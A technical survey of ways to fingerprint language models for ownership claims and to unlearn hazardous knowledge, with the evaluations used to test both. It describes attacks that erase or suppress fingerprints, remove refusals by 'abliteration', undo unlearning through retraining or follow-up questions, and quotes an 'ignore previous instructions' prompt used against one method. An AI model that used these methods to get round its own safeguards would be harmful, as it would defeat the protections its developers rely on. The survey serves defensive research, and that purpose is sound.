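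### Thousands of fingerprints in one model

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) argue that an owner needs far more than ten fingerprints. Each check can reveal the prompts it uses, and other hosts can then block them. An owner who gives copies to many users may also want different fingerprints in each copy, to find out whose copy leaked.

Fingerprinting a model by training it to give random answers to natural questions pulls it away from its normal behaviour, and performance drops sharply after a few hundred fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues instead choose answers that are unusual but sensible. They rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. With this method they put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B without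 a significant loss on benchmarks. When they inserted 8,192 and then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, over 60% of the fingerprints survived.

A large set can tolerate such losses without many false matches. If the owner picks each answer from k candidates and claims a model when more than m of M prompts match, the false positive rate is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right)$$

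With three candidate answers per prompt and a requirement that more than 60% of responses match, an unrelated model has at most a 24% chance of passing with ten prompts and about a one in 1.5 million chance with 100. These limits are pessimistic because they allow for an unrelated model that gives the secret answer a third of the time.

Users with different copies can compare answers. If the copies disagree on a prompt, the prompt may be a fingerprint, and the group can refuse to answer it. Nasery and colleagues therefore put each fingerprint in a random selection of copies, so that any small group will have some in common. They simulated 2,048 copies, each with a 24.3% chance of receiving any given fingerprint. Out of 2,048 fingerprints, three colluding copies would share about 29. The owner gives a copy one point for each of its fingerprints that the group's service reveals, so each colluder's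 copy would score about 29 and an innocent user's about 7.

Detection was nearly perfect with more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 per copy. The number of fingerprints that guarantees detection grows quickly with the size of the colluding group, by a factor of about 25 from three members to four. Larger groups also need more compute, because they have to run every member's copy on every request.

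Russinovich and colleagues propose giving every pair of copies at least two fingerprints in common. For 2,048 copies, this would take more than four million fingerprints, with 4,094 in each copy.

### Refusal directions

An owner who has already released a model can't add a fingerprint to the copies in circulation, but may be able to identify them by a trait the model already has. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) use the way a model refuses harmful requests. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average the internal activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives a direction in the model's activation space, and they compare two models by the cosine of the angle between their directions.

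The method matched all 76 altered models, which came from six base models, to the right family. Quantized copies had similarities of at least 0.966 to their originals, and merged models had similarities of about 0.67 to 0.79. The similarity fell to about 0.5 for two copies with their refusals disabled, one of which had been "abliterated" like the model in the Prime Intellect incident. A pruned Llama had a similarity of only about 0.3 to its relatives. No similarity exceeded 0.031 across 28 pairs of unrelated models, so a threshold of 0.2 separated related from unrelated models in every case.

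The near-zero similarities between the refusal directions of separately trained models do not show that the models refuse differently. Their average size is about 0.012, roughly what two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would give. Models trained separately arrange their internal coordinates differently, so their refusal directions would look unrelated even if they refused in the same way. A copy with rearranged coordinates could also look unrelated to the original without behaving any differently. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they have not tested attacks aimed at their fingerprint.

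### Changes from layer to layer

Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring only lengths, which don't depend on the order of a model's coordinates. Their method, TrFP, records the activations after each layer as the model processes a text. For each layer, it calculates how far the activations moved relative to their previous length, how that figure differs from the previous layer's, and how far the activations now are from where they started.

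Suppose a model has only two activations, which start at (3, 4), move to (6, 8) after the first layer and then to (6, 3) after the second. Each layer moves them a distance of 5. The relative change is 1 in the first layer, where the starting length is 5, and 0.5 in the second, where it is 10. The activations end about 3.2 from where they started. TrFP calculates these figures for 200 private texts, standardises them and averages the cosine similarity between the two models. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a match.

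The test set had 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models from seven families. Tang and colleagues applied the same threshold to five other methods. They left quantized models out of the PCS test because PCS can't compare them.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that reordering doesn't change | 93.9% | 100% |
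| REEF | Activations | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Activations along chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Attention patterns | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

REEF fails partly because its similarity score rises when there are many activations and few texts, and two sets of random numbers can score 0.976. After Tang and colleagues corrected this bias, unrelated trained models still averaged 0.69, probably because models trained on similar text represent it in similar ways.

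Xu and Sheng nevertheless report 100% accuracy for REEF. They asked only which of six families was closest, and a method can rank the right parent first even if it scores every unrelated model above the threshold. In a dispute, the suspect model may have no parent among the candidates, so Tang and colleagues' test is more relevant.

TrFP's perfect score is also limited evidence, because the 672 pairs repeat the same 21 pairings of seven families. If each pairing counted as one independent trial, 21 successes would be compatible with an error rate as high as 13%.

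TrFP was more robust against an attacker who knew the method but not the owner's texts. When the attacker trained the model against their own texts, similarity fell towards −1 on those texts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's.

Both TrFP and the refusal method need the suspect model's activations. An owner can get these from downloadable weights, but for a hosted model the provider would have to cooperate or a court would have to order access. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes a method that needs only text. The method modifies a prompt until the protected model gives an answer it would otherwise be unlikely to give, then checks whether the suspect gives the same answer. Restricting the suspect to a fixed set of answers makes scoring easier but does not by itself prove that the suspect is a copy, because unrelated models may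 share public knowledge.

Natural traits also allow false claims of ownership. Xiong, Wu and colleagues point out in *iSeal* that anyone with access to a model can extract such a trait and claim it as their own. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* describes one response, FIT-Print, which optimises the test inputs to produce a signature specific to the model. An owner using any of these methods should still have dated evidence that they held the model first.

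### Removing or suppressing a fingerprint

Brief fine-tuning on mismatched questions and answers can erase an inserted fingerprint. In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of fingerprint, including Chain & Hash, on three models with about 7 billion parameters. The match rate fell from 100% to zero in all nine combinations of fingerprint and model. The process used fewer than 1,000 examples and had little effect on benchmark scores.

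Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on as few as 300 examples also erased Chain & Hash from Llama 2. In contrast, Russinovich and colleagues found that their fingerprints usually survived much longer training. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2024 version of Chain & Hash, and the results may differ because the two teams trained the fingerprints differently. An owner should therefore test the fingerprint on their own model instead of relying on published survival rates.

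A thief who controls the endpoint can keep a model's fingerprint out of its answers without removing it from the weights. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten fingerprinting schemes this way while keeping the models useful to ordinary customers. For eight of the schemes, every test prompt failed to reveal the fingerprint. These included Chain & Hash and Nasery's own method for inserting thousands of fingerprints, so having many fingerprints doesn't help if the host can suppress them all. For the other two schemes, 94% and 65% of the prompts failed. The paper's summary overstates these two results by describing all ten schemes as completely bypassed.

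If the owner accepts the secret answer anywhere in a reply, instead of only at the start, the answer is harder to suppress but accidental matches are more likely. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains the model to organise its answers in a recognisable way when asked about a chosen subject, rather than to give a fixed answer. The owner then looks for that structure in replies to natural questions.

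### Keeping the secret outside the model

To prove ownership of a model in court, the owner has to reveal at least one secret prompt and its answer. The defendant can pass these to another thief, who trains the model to forget them, so they can't be used as evidence in the next case. Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal to remain effective after such a disclosure.

In iSeal, a registration authority chooses a random 128-bit key to set up an encoder, a small program that turns passages of text into strings of apparently random characters. The owner trains the model to recover the passages from these strings. In each dispute, the judge encodes a different registered passage, sends the string to the suspect model and measures how closely the reply resembles the original. Small edits to the reply don't defeat the test, because the judge accepts a close resemblance and the model's output includes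 an error-correcting code.

In the experiments, iSeal kept a 100% success rate across 12 models and more than ten attacks. After an attacker trained the model to forget one disclosed pair, the other passages still worked, while the two older fingerprints in the comparison largely disappeared. That experiment tested only one disclosure. Many disclosures could be more dangerous, because the encoder is a two-layer linear model and an attacker can often reconstruct a linear function from enough examples.

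A host could also refuse the encoded prompts, because they look nothing like ordinary requests. Fingerprinting can lower the model's performance too. Mistral 7B's score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell from 64% to 55%, though Llama 2 13B's fell by only one point.

### Using forgotten answers as a fingerprint

*ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates a fingerprint by selective unlearning. The method takes 100 natural questions that the model answers confidently and trains it to make those answers very unlikely, while keeping its behaviour on other examples. The owner then looks for a model that fails to give those answers. There is no secret reply for a host to find and suppress, and the questions read more naturally than those of Chain & Hash.

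The fingerprint matched on all 100 questions both before and after an equal merge with another Mistral model. In the same test, Chain & Hash's match rate fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues merged a different pair of models by a similar method and found that 80% of Chain & Hash's fingerprints survived, another sign that these rates depend heavily on the set-up.

Further training weakens this fingerprint by bringing back the forgotten answers. When the owner could see probabilities, the match rate fell to 87% after 1,000 steps, 61% after 5,000 and 23% after 20,000. When the owner could see only text, it ended at 18%. If the forgotten material were dangerous, its recovery would also be a safety failure.

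Missing answers are also ambiguous evidence. The text test counts a match when the reply shares essentially no words with the expected answer, so a model that refused every question or replied in another language would match on all 100 questions. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds so that the unrelated models they tried produced almost no false matches, but an owner should also ask similar questions that the fingerprinted model can still answer. If the suspect model fails those too, its missing answers are not evidence of where it came from.

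### What a match proves in a dispute

A match on a registered, inserted fingerprint is good evidence that the suspect model descends from the fingerprinted one, if the test has a low false positive rate at the number of queries used. The match doesn't show who copied the model or whether a licence allowed it. A customer of an unofficial reseller also couldn't use it to determine whether the endpoint serves the advertised version or a cheaper derivative.

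A further problem with natural traits is that two models may share them through a common ancestor. A quantized Llama 3.1 8B and Nvidia's Nemoguard, which was adapted from Llama 3.1 8B, have refusal directions with a similarity of 0.95, although neither derives from the other. If two companies each fine-tune Llama, a match like this between their models is no evidence that one copied the other. A fingerprint that the first company inserted during its own fine-tuning could show whether the second company copied its model or only started from the same base.

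Fingerprinting can support several owners' claims to a merged model at once. EvoLLM-JP, a Japanese model, combines three others, and TrFP gives it a similarity of about 0.8 to each. These scores are evidence that it descends from all three, but they don't measure how much each contributed.

A failed match is weak evidence that a model was developed independently, since the host may have erased or suppressed the fingerprint. If the stakes justify it, the owner can ask a court for access to the weights, where the host can't hide a fingerprint by editing the model's answers.

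## Removing chosen knowledge by unlearning

ForgetMark uses unlearning to mark a model, but developers more often consider unlearning as a way to remove knowledge that could help a user do harm. Training a model to refuse leaves that knowledge in the weights. A user may still reach it with a cleverly worded prompt, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Unlearning targets the knowledge itself, though it can't reveal or prevent later changes to the model.

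The threat determines how thorough the removal has to be. A publisher may be satisfied if a model stops reproducing a book when users ask for it in ordinary ways. For hazardous knowledge, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher standard, which is that the model should be equivalent to one retrained without the material. None of the methods the paper reviews meets this standard. The paper also applies it to backdoors, where an operator who doesn't know the trigger has no examples for the model to forget.

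### The target

The forget set is the data whose influence should go, and the retain set is the data on which performance should stay the same. Let p* be the output distribution of a model trained from the start without the forget set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define unlearning as the search for

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p\in\mathcal P} D(p,p^*)$$

where D is a measure of the distance between two distributions and 𝒫 is the set of distributions that the method can produce. This target is not a model that refuses. A model that has never read about some author will often guess when asked where she was born, so a fluent wrong answer can be closer to p* than "I don't know".

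Retraining without the forget set would reach the target exactly, but is rarely affordable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. A commonly used forget set of biology papers has about 150 million tokens. Unlearning with one pass over those papers and an equal amount of retained text would process less than a thousandth as much text as retraining. Retraining also requires finding every relevant document in the original data.

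Training a model to match the outputs of one that never learned something isn't quite enough to remove that knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model that knew English and Korean to imitate one that had only seen English. The two models' outputs became almost identical, but the imitator relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. Its weights evidently still held something useful for Korean that wasn't apparent from its outputs.

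### Removing data and removing an ability

European data protection law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data. For such a request, the forget set is a definite part of the training data and the retain set is everything else, so the target of unlearning is clear.

An ability is not confined to a definite set of training examples. Suppose a developer deletes every multiplication problem from the training data. A capable model that can still add may work out 3 × 4 as 4 + 4 + 4. Similarly, deleting the papers on how to make a particular virus spread more easily leaves the genetics textbooks, from which a strong model might reconstruct some of the method. Even a model retrained from scratch without the deleted data could therefore have the ability that the developer wanted to remove.

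When the aim is to remove an ability, the two sets are only samples of what the model should and shouldn't be able to do. The method has to generalise from the forget set to related material outside it without damaging legitimate knowledge. This is hard in practice largely because nobody can draw an exact line between that material and legitimate knowledge.

### Gradient ascent

Training adjusts the weights to make the correct text more likely. The simplest unlearning method does the reverse on the forget set D_f, by minimising

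$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x. The method is called "gradient ascent" because it climbs the ordinary training loss instead of descending it. It moves the weights along a new path rather than back along the one taken in the original training, and Shankar and colleagues conclude that it leaves the model's internal representations largely intact.

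Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. For a one-token answer with probability p, the push on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p. The push is 0.33 at a probability of 67% and 0.99 at 1%, so the method pushes hardest on answers that the model has already stopped giving. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model produces gibberish. In their mildest test, gradient ascent did best at the sixth update and then deteriorated drastically.

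Developers usually add a term for the retain set:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

The retain term can be the ordinary training loss on retained text or the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's. The weight λ sets how strongly this term limits the damage from unlearning.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget term so that the push fades. It comes from a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, and it keeps only the worse ones. With π_ref as the original model, the loss is

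$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied, for each example, by

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models agree, so W is 1. Once an answer has become 100 times less likely, W is about 0.02 if β is 1, and the example has almost no further effect. If β is 0.1, W is still 0.77, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights a distance proportional to the number of updates, while NPO moves them a distance proportional only to the logarithm of that number.

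Researchers tested negative preference optimization (NPO) on TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because the model learns these authors by fine-tuning, retraining it without some of them takes little compute, so the researchers could compare each unlearning method with a model retrained without the forgotten authors. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed the forgetting test while keeping most of the model's usefulness. It gave fluent, wrong answers about the forgotten authors. Models trained to say "I don't know" tended to say it in reply to common-sense questions too.

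The forgetting test is lenient, because a method passes if a statistical comparison with the retrained model gives a p-value above 0.05, which means only that the comparison found no clear difference. TOFU is also an easy case in one respect, since a few rounds of fine-tuning are unlikely to embed invented biographies as deeply as pretraining embeds knowledge of biology.

### Representation misdirection

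Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it for hazardous knowledge. It pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction and holds those on retained text steady:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RMU}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_t\|h_t-c\,u\|^2\right]}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb E_{D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_t\|h_t-h_t^{0}\|^2\right]}_{\text{retain}}$$

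The activation of token t at one chosen layer is h_t, and h_t⁰ is its value in the original model. L_f and L_r are the numbers of tokens in the two texts. The vector u is a fixed unit vector, c sets how large the activations on hazardous text should become, and α weights the retain term. Later layers can't make much use of large activations that point in a meaningless direction. Li and colleagues found that it was enough to compute the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it.

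To illustrate both terms, suppose the layer multiplies each token's input by a matrix of weights. A hazardous token has input (1, 0) and activation (3, 1), and a retained token has input (0.6, 0.8) and activation (2, 5). Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the target for the hazardous token is (6, 8).

The hazardous activation differs from its target by (−3, −7), so the forget loss is 9 + 49 = 58. The gradient is twice that difference, (−6, −14). With a step size of 0.1, the update moves the activation by (0.6, 1.4) to (3.6, 2.4), and the forget loss drops to about 37.

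However, the update changes weights that the retained token also passes through. The two inputs have a dot product of 0.6, so the retained activation moves 0.6 times as far, by (0.36, 0.84). The retain term was zero before this update, so it couldn't prevent this shift. It counteracts the shift on the next update, here with α set to 5.

| | Hazardous token | Retained token |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | (3, 1) | (2, 5) |
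| After one update | (3.6, 2.4) | (2.36, 5.84) |
| After two updates | (3.86, 3.02) | (2.29, 5.67) |

In the second update, the retained activation moved back toward its old value, but the hazardous one moved less than half as far as it had in the first. If the inputs had been at right angles, the terms would not have interfered. The more closely the model's activations for a harmless text resemble those for hazardous texts, the harder it is to change one without changing the other.

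Ren and colleagues class RMU as a suppression method, meaning that it is designed to stop the model from using the knowledge without necessarily removing it. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, but note growing evidence that these too may only suppress the knowledge.

### The WMDP benchmark and RMU's first results

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions at a cost of more than $200,000. An early release had 4,157 questions, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668.

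Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so WMDP's questions cover related knowledge, such as the components of a hazardous technique or the steps that lead up to it. To check whether this is a fair proxy, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

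The forget set for biology consisted of research papers, and the one for cybersecurity came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. RMU never trained on the benchmark's questions. Li and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU and conversation with MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10. These were the results in 2024:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
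|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Random guessing would score 25%. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr. SCRUB, the best of the three on biology, left the biology score at 43.8% and cut the MMLU score to 51.2%.

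An ideally unlearned model would not necessarily score near 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so a model that lacked the hazardous facts but could read the questions normally might score well above 31%. RMU's scores probably arise because the model can no longer process such questions properly, as the method intends, and not merely because it lacks the answers.

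### Side effects on related knowledge

RMU lowers a model's average MMLU score only slightly, but the loss is larger in subjects close to the removed knowledge. Li and colleagues report that the model kept its knowledge of college biology and college computer science but did far worse on virology and computer security, including introductory material. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if they all count equally, a drop of 30 percentage points in one lowers the average by only about half a point. An operator should therefore check the closest subjects separately.

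The choice of retained text contributes to this. Li and colleagues prepared harmless biology and computing texts but found that RMU worked better with general encyclopedia articles, because texts too close to the forget set taught the model the unwanted knowledge again. But encyclopedia articles give RMU little information about which parts of virology to spare. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to the perturbation itself, which treats all the features of an activation alike, and proposes changing features selectively.

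Results also vary widely between set-ups. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), RMU reduced the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B from 65.1% to 52.8% when the target was cybersecurity, and to 45.5% when it was biology. The loss in the original experiments was only one or two points. The model, the forget and retain sets, and the tuning all differed, so an operator can't assume that a published side effect will carry over to another model.

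### Choosing which components to change

Xiao and colleagues designed minor component unlearning (MCU) to make unlearning harder to reverse. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's activations vary most. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the few dominant components that account for most of the variation. Many different texts share these components, so an attacker who retrains the model on a few related texts soon restores them.

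Their theory, which treats the network as approximately linear, puts the share of a change that T steps of retraining undo at

$$1-e^{-k\sigma^2T}$$

where σ² is the variance along the component and k is a constant. If a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one, then by the time the attacker has undone 95% of the change along the first, only about 3% of the change along the second is gone.

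MCU therefore removes the average activation and the leading components from each activation before calculating the forget loss. In the earlier example, suppose the first coordinate is dominant. MCU changes the gradient on the hazardous token from RMU's (−6, −14) to (0, −14), so the first update moves the activation from (3, 1) to (3, 2.4) and leaves the dominant coordinate unchanged.

MCU alone does not protect general knowledge. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, including those for a related technique, CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), which removes dominant components from the gradient instead of the loss.

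| Method | Cybersecurity: WMDP | Cybersecurity: MMLU | Biology: WMDP | Biology: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 65.1% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 52.8% | 26.7% | 45.5% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 49.3% | 28.0% | 46.5% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 64.1% | 27.9% | 63.7% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 64.7% | 32.2% | 63.5% |

Adding MCU to plain RMU lowered MMLU by 3.5 points in the cybersecurity test, although Xiao and colleagues write that MCU leaves general performance as good as before or better. CIR accounts for nearly all the improvement in MMLU, so an operator who wants MCU's resistance to retraining should use MCU and CIR together.

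*A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (Tian and Zhou, AAAI 2026) introduces ALMPU (adaptive localized memory perturbation unlearning), which selects where to intervene among the attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. The method freezes the model, gives each head a set of adjustable multipliers, and trains these on the forget set with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero. The heads whose multipliers grow most presumably matter most to the hazardous knowledge. In Zephyr 7B, these heads were concentrated in layers 5 to 9, around layer 7, which RMU uses.

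ALMPU then alternates between making an RMU update to the weights and adjusting small perturbations to the chosen heads so that the model's answers on hazardous text move back towards the original ones. Training the model to unlearn despite these perturbations is meant to make the unlearning harder to reverse.

According to the published description, the RMU step leaves out the perturbations, but then they could not influence the weights. The explanation makes sense only if the perturbations stay active while the model unlearns. Tian and Zhou report that accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.6% to 29.9%, about the same as with RMU, and that the resulting model was more resistant to retraining on hazardous text. They give no scores for general knowledge, so the effect on the model's other abilities is unknown.

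### Distillation after unlearning

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities on a large amount of text. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first unlearn the teacher, then distil it into a student with random starting weights. Because the student never receives the teacher's weights, it can't inherit knowledge that remains in them but doesn't show in the outputs, though it does inherit the teacher's faults. In an arithmetic test, a teacher unlearned with RMU solved only 62% of the problems it was meant to remain able to solve, compared with 80% for one trained to give evenly spread predictions on the forget set. The RMU teacher also produced a less robust student.

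Training a student from scratch costs about as much as training any other model of its size. A variant called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs) starts from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{teacher}}+\alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the teacher's weights to discard. With α at 0.6, β at 0.1 and a noise value of −0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 − 0.012 = 0.188. Distillation then repairs the general damage. More damage takes more distillation to repair but leaves less of the unwanted knowledge behind.

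At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It took 60–80% of the computation that training from scratch would and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That is still a lot of computation for correcting a finished model, although a developer who already planned to distil the model would only have to add the unlearning step. The main experiments used small models, including one with 100 million parameters, and forget sets with sharp boundaries, such as Korean text. Lee and colleagues also found an improvement on WMDP, where the boundary is less clear.

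*DUET* (2026) saves compute by using the original model as the teacher, with a prompt that steers it away from the subject. On 500 questions about Harry Potter, the prompt cut the original model's score from 40.0 to 4.5, and the model distilled from it scored 6.0 without any prompt. When users told the models to ignore previous instructions, the prompted teacher's score rose to 37.6, but the distilled model's rose only to 7.3.

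### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer who knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn can leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology related to weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers in the WMDP forget set. They flagged any training document with at least two of these terms, and a small classifier could then judge whether the document was hazardous. More than 90% of documents weren't flagged and skipped the classifier, so it needed less than 1% of the computation used for training.

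The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keywords flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Using the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed there to 4.96%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as acceptable.

The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. When O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology. They also withstood far more retraining than models with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that pushes activations on harmful text at right angles to their original direction. Circuit breaking gave lower scores than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which fits the suspicion that a very low score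 on them can be a sign of disruption as well as ignorance.

The researchers went further and added documents with false biology to the final training phase. But this often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the models learned to exploit patterns in the answers even from false biology.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that a user puts in the prompt or a search tool retrieves. The filtered models did well when the questions came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but only until an attacker also retrained them. The ability to use new material can be useful in a hosted model, since the provider could give approved virologists access to a database that other users can't search. Filtering also doesn't help if the developer discovers the problem after training, or if the operator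 only has a finished model from someone else.

### Choices for the operator

The most important decision for an operator with a finished model is what to put in the forget set. Li and colleagues concentrated on knowledge mainly useful for attack, because removing safety procedures would hurt defenders. They did not try to unlearn the chemistry in WMDP because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. The retain set needs to be close enough to the forget set to protect related subjects, without containing the knowledge the model is supposed to lose.

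RMU also requires choosing a layer. The published choice, layer 7, applies to Zephyr 7B, and a model with a different number of layers needs its own search. ALMPU's experiments suggest that a wider intervention isn't always stronger. Perturbing every head in the chosen layer left accuracy on the hazardous questions at 36.1% before any attack, compared with 29.9% when only the selected heads were perturbed.

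The strength of unlearning depends on the size of the push, the weight of the retain term and the number of updates. Raising the retain term's weight doesn't always weaken forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0 to 2 in NPO, the model became more useful and closer to the retrained target, probably because it kept its ability to write normal sentences. At a weight of 5, the model was more useful still but forgetting was worse. An operator therefore has to try several settings and measure both usefulness and forgetting each time.

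Li and colleagues suggest offering two models if every setting that removes enough hazardous knowledge also damages legitimate work. The public would get the unlearned model, and approved users such as security professionals and virologists would get the original. The provider would have to protect the original's weights and check who is using it.

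## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is gone

An unlearned model that gets hazardous questions wrong may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped using it. Testers tell the difference by trying to bring the knowledge back. The mildest tests only ask questions. Stronger ones change the model, by compressing it, fine-tuning it on unrelated text, or retraining it on the forgotten subject. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, measures recovery as

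$$R_A = A_f(M_a) - A_f(M_u)$$

A_f is accuracy on questions about the forgotten material, M_u is the unlearned model, and M_a is that model either after an attack or when given altered questions. If accuracy rises from 27% to 55%, the recovery is 28 percentage points.

### Direct questions

A low score on direct questions is necessary to show that knowledge is gone, but it is weak evidence on its own. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.970 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and answer quality when used to remove 1% of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. One pass of retraining on the forgotten examples still weakened the result.

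Direct questions can also miss damage to knowledge that nobody asked to remove. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing knowledge of one entity, such as a person or a brand, can degrade knowledge of others that share its internal representation, even if they seem unrelated. The model often still answers questions about the damaged entity fluently but wrongly. The provider's check covers only the entity in the request, so the model passes. The damage can be accidental, or someone can cause it deliberately by choosing which removals to request.

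To find such overlaps, the researchers put each name into the same set of sentences and average the model's activations on the name. They rescale these averages to remove the directions that all names share, then compare names by cosine similarity. Two entities count as overlapping if their similarity reaches 0.9 in any layer. A provider can use this measure to choose control questions, because questions only on neighbouring topics would miss much of the damage.

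### Rephrased questions and conversations

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, list earlier studies that recovered forgotten facts by rewording questions or translating them. Ordinary follow-up questions can be enough. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, put WMDP's biology questions to unlearned models and then gave them a second chance. One follow-up told the model that its answer was wrong, and another only asked it to reconsider. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

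| Model | First answer | After "that was wrong" | After "please reconsider" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 83.0% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL retain term | 25.8% | 72.0% | 48.2% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 69.7% | 47.8% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 31.9% | 26.8% |

The actual recovery is smaller than the middle column suggests, because only wrong answers get a second attempt. A model that guessed among the three remaining options would rise from 25% to 50% without knowing anything. The request to reconsider doesn't reveal that the first answer was wrong, so a guesser would stay at 25%, and the rise to about 48% is better evidence that the knowledge survived. On another model, Zephyr 7B, the same request brought the gradient ascent and NPO versions to only 25–37%.

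RMU showed little recovery, but the model also rarely changed its answers. When told that an answer was wrong, the RMU version of Llama chose a different one only 18% of the time, while the original almost always did. When Pan and Wang removed its first answer from the options, it picked the right one 37% of the time, against 33% for guessing. They suspect that the model has become rigid rather than lost the knowledge. Strengthening gradient ascent and NPO similarly reduced both recovery and the number of changed answers.

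Pan and Wang also held a conversation with each model before asking the test question. A simulated user confirmed right answers and corrected wrong ones. Many of the Llama models recovered some knowledge even after open-ended questions about an unrelated subject. Zephyr's recovery depended more on whether the earlier questions were multiple-choice, like the test question, and the effect was stronger when their content was related. A tester should therefore ask some of the hazardous questions at the end of ordinary conversations.

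### Optimised prompts

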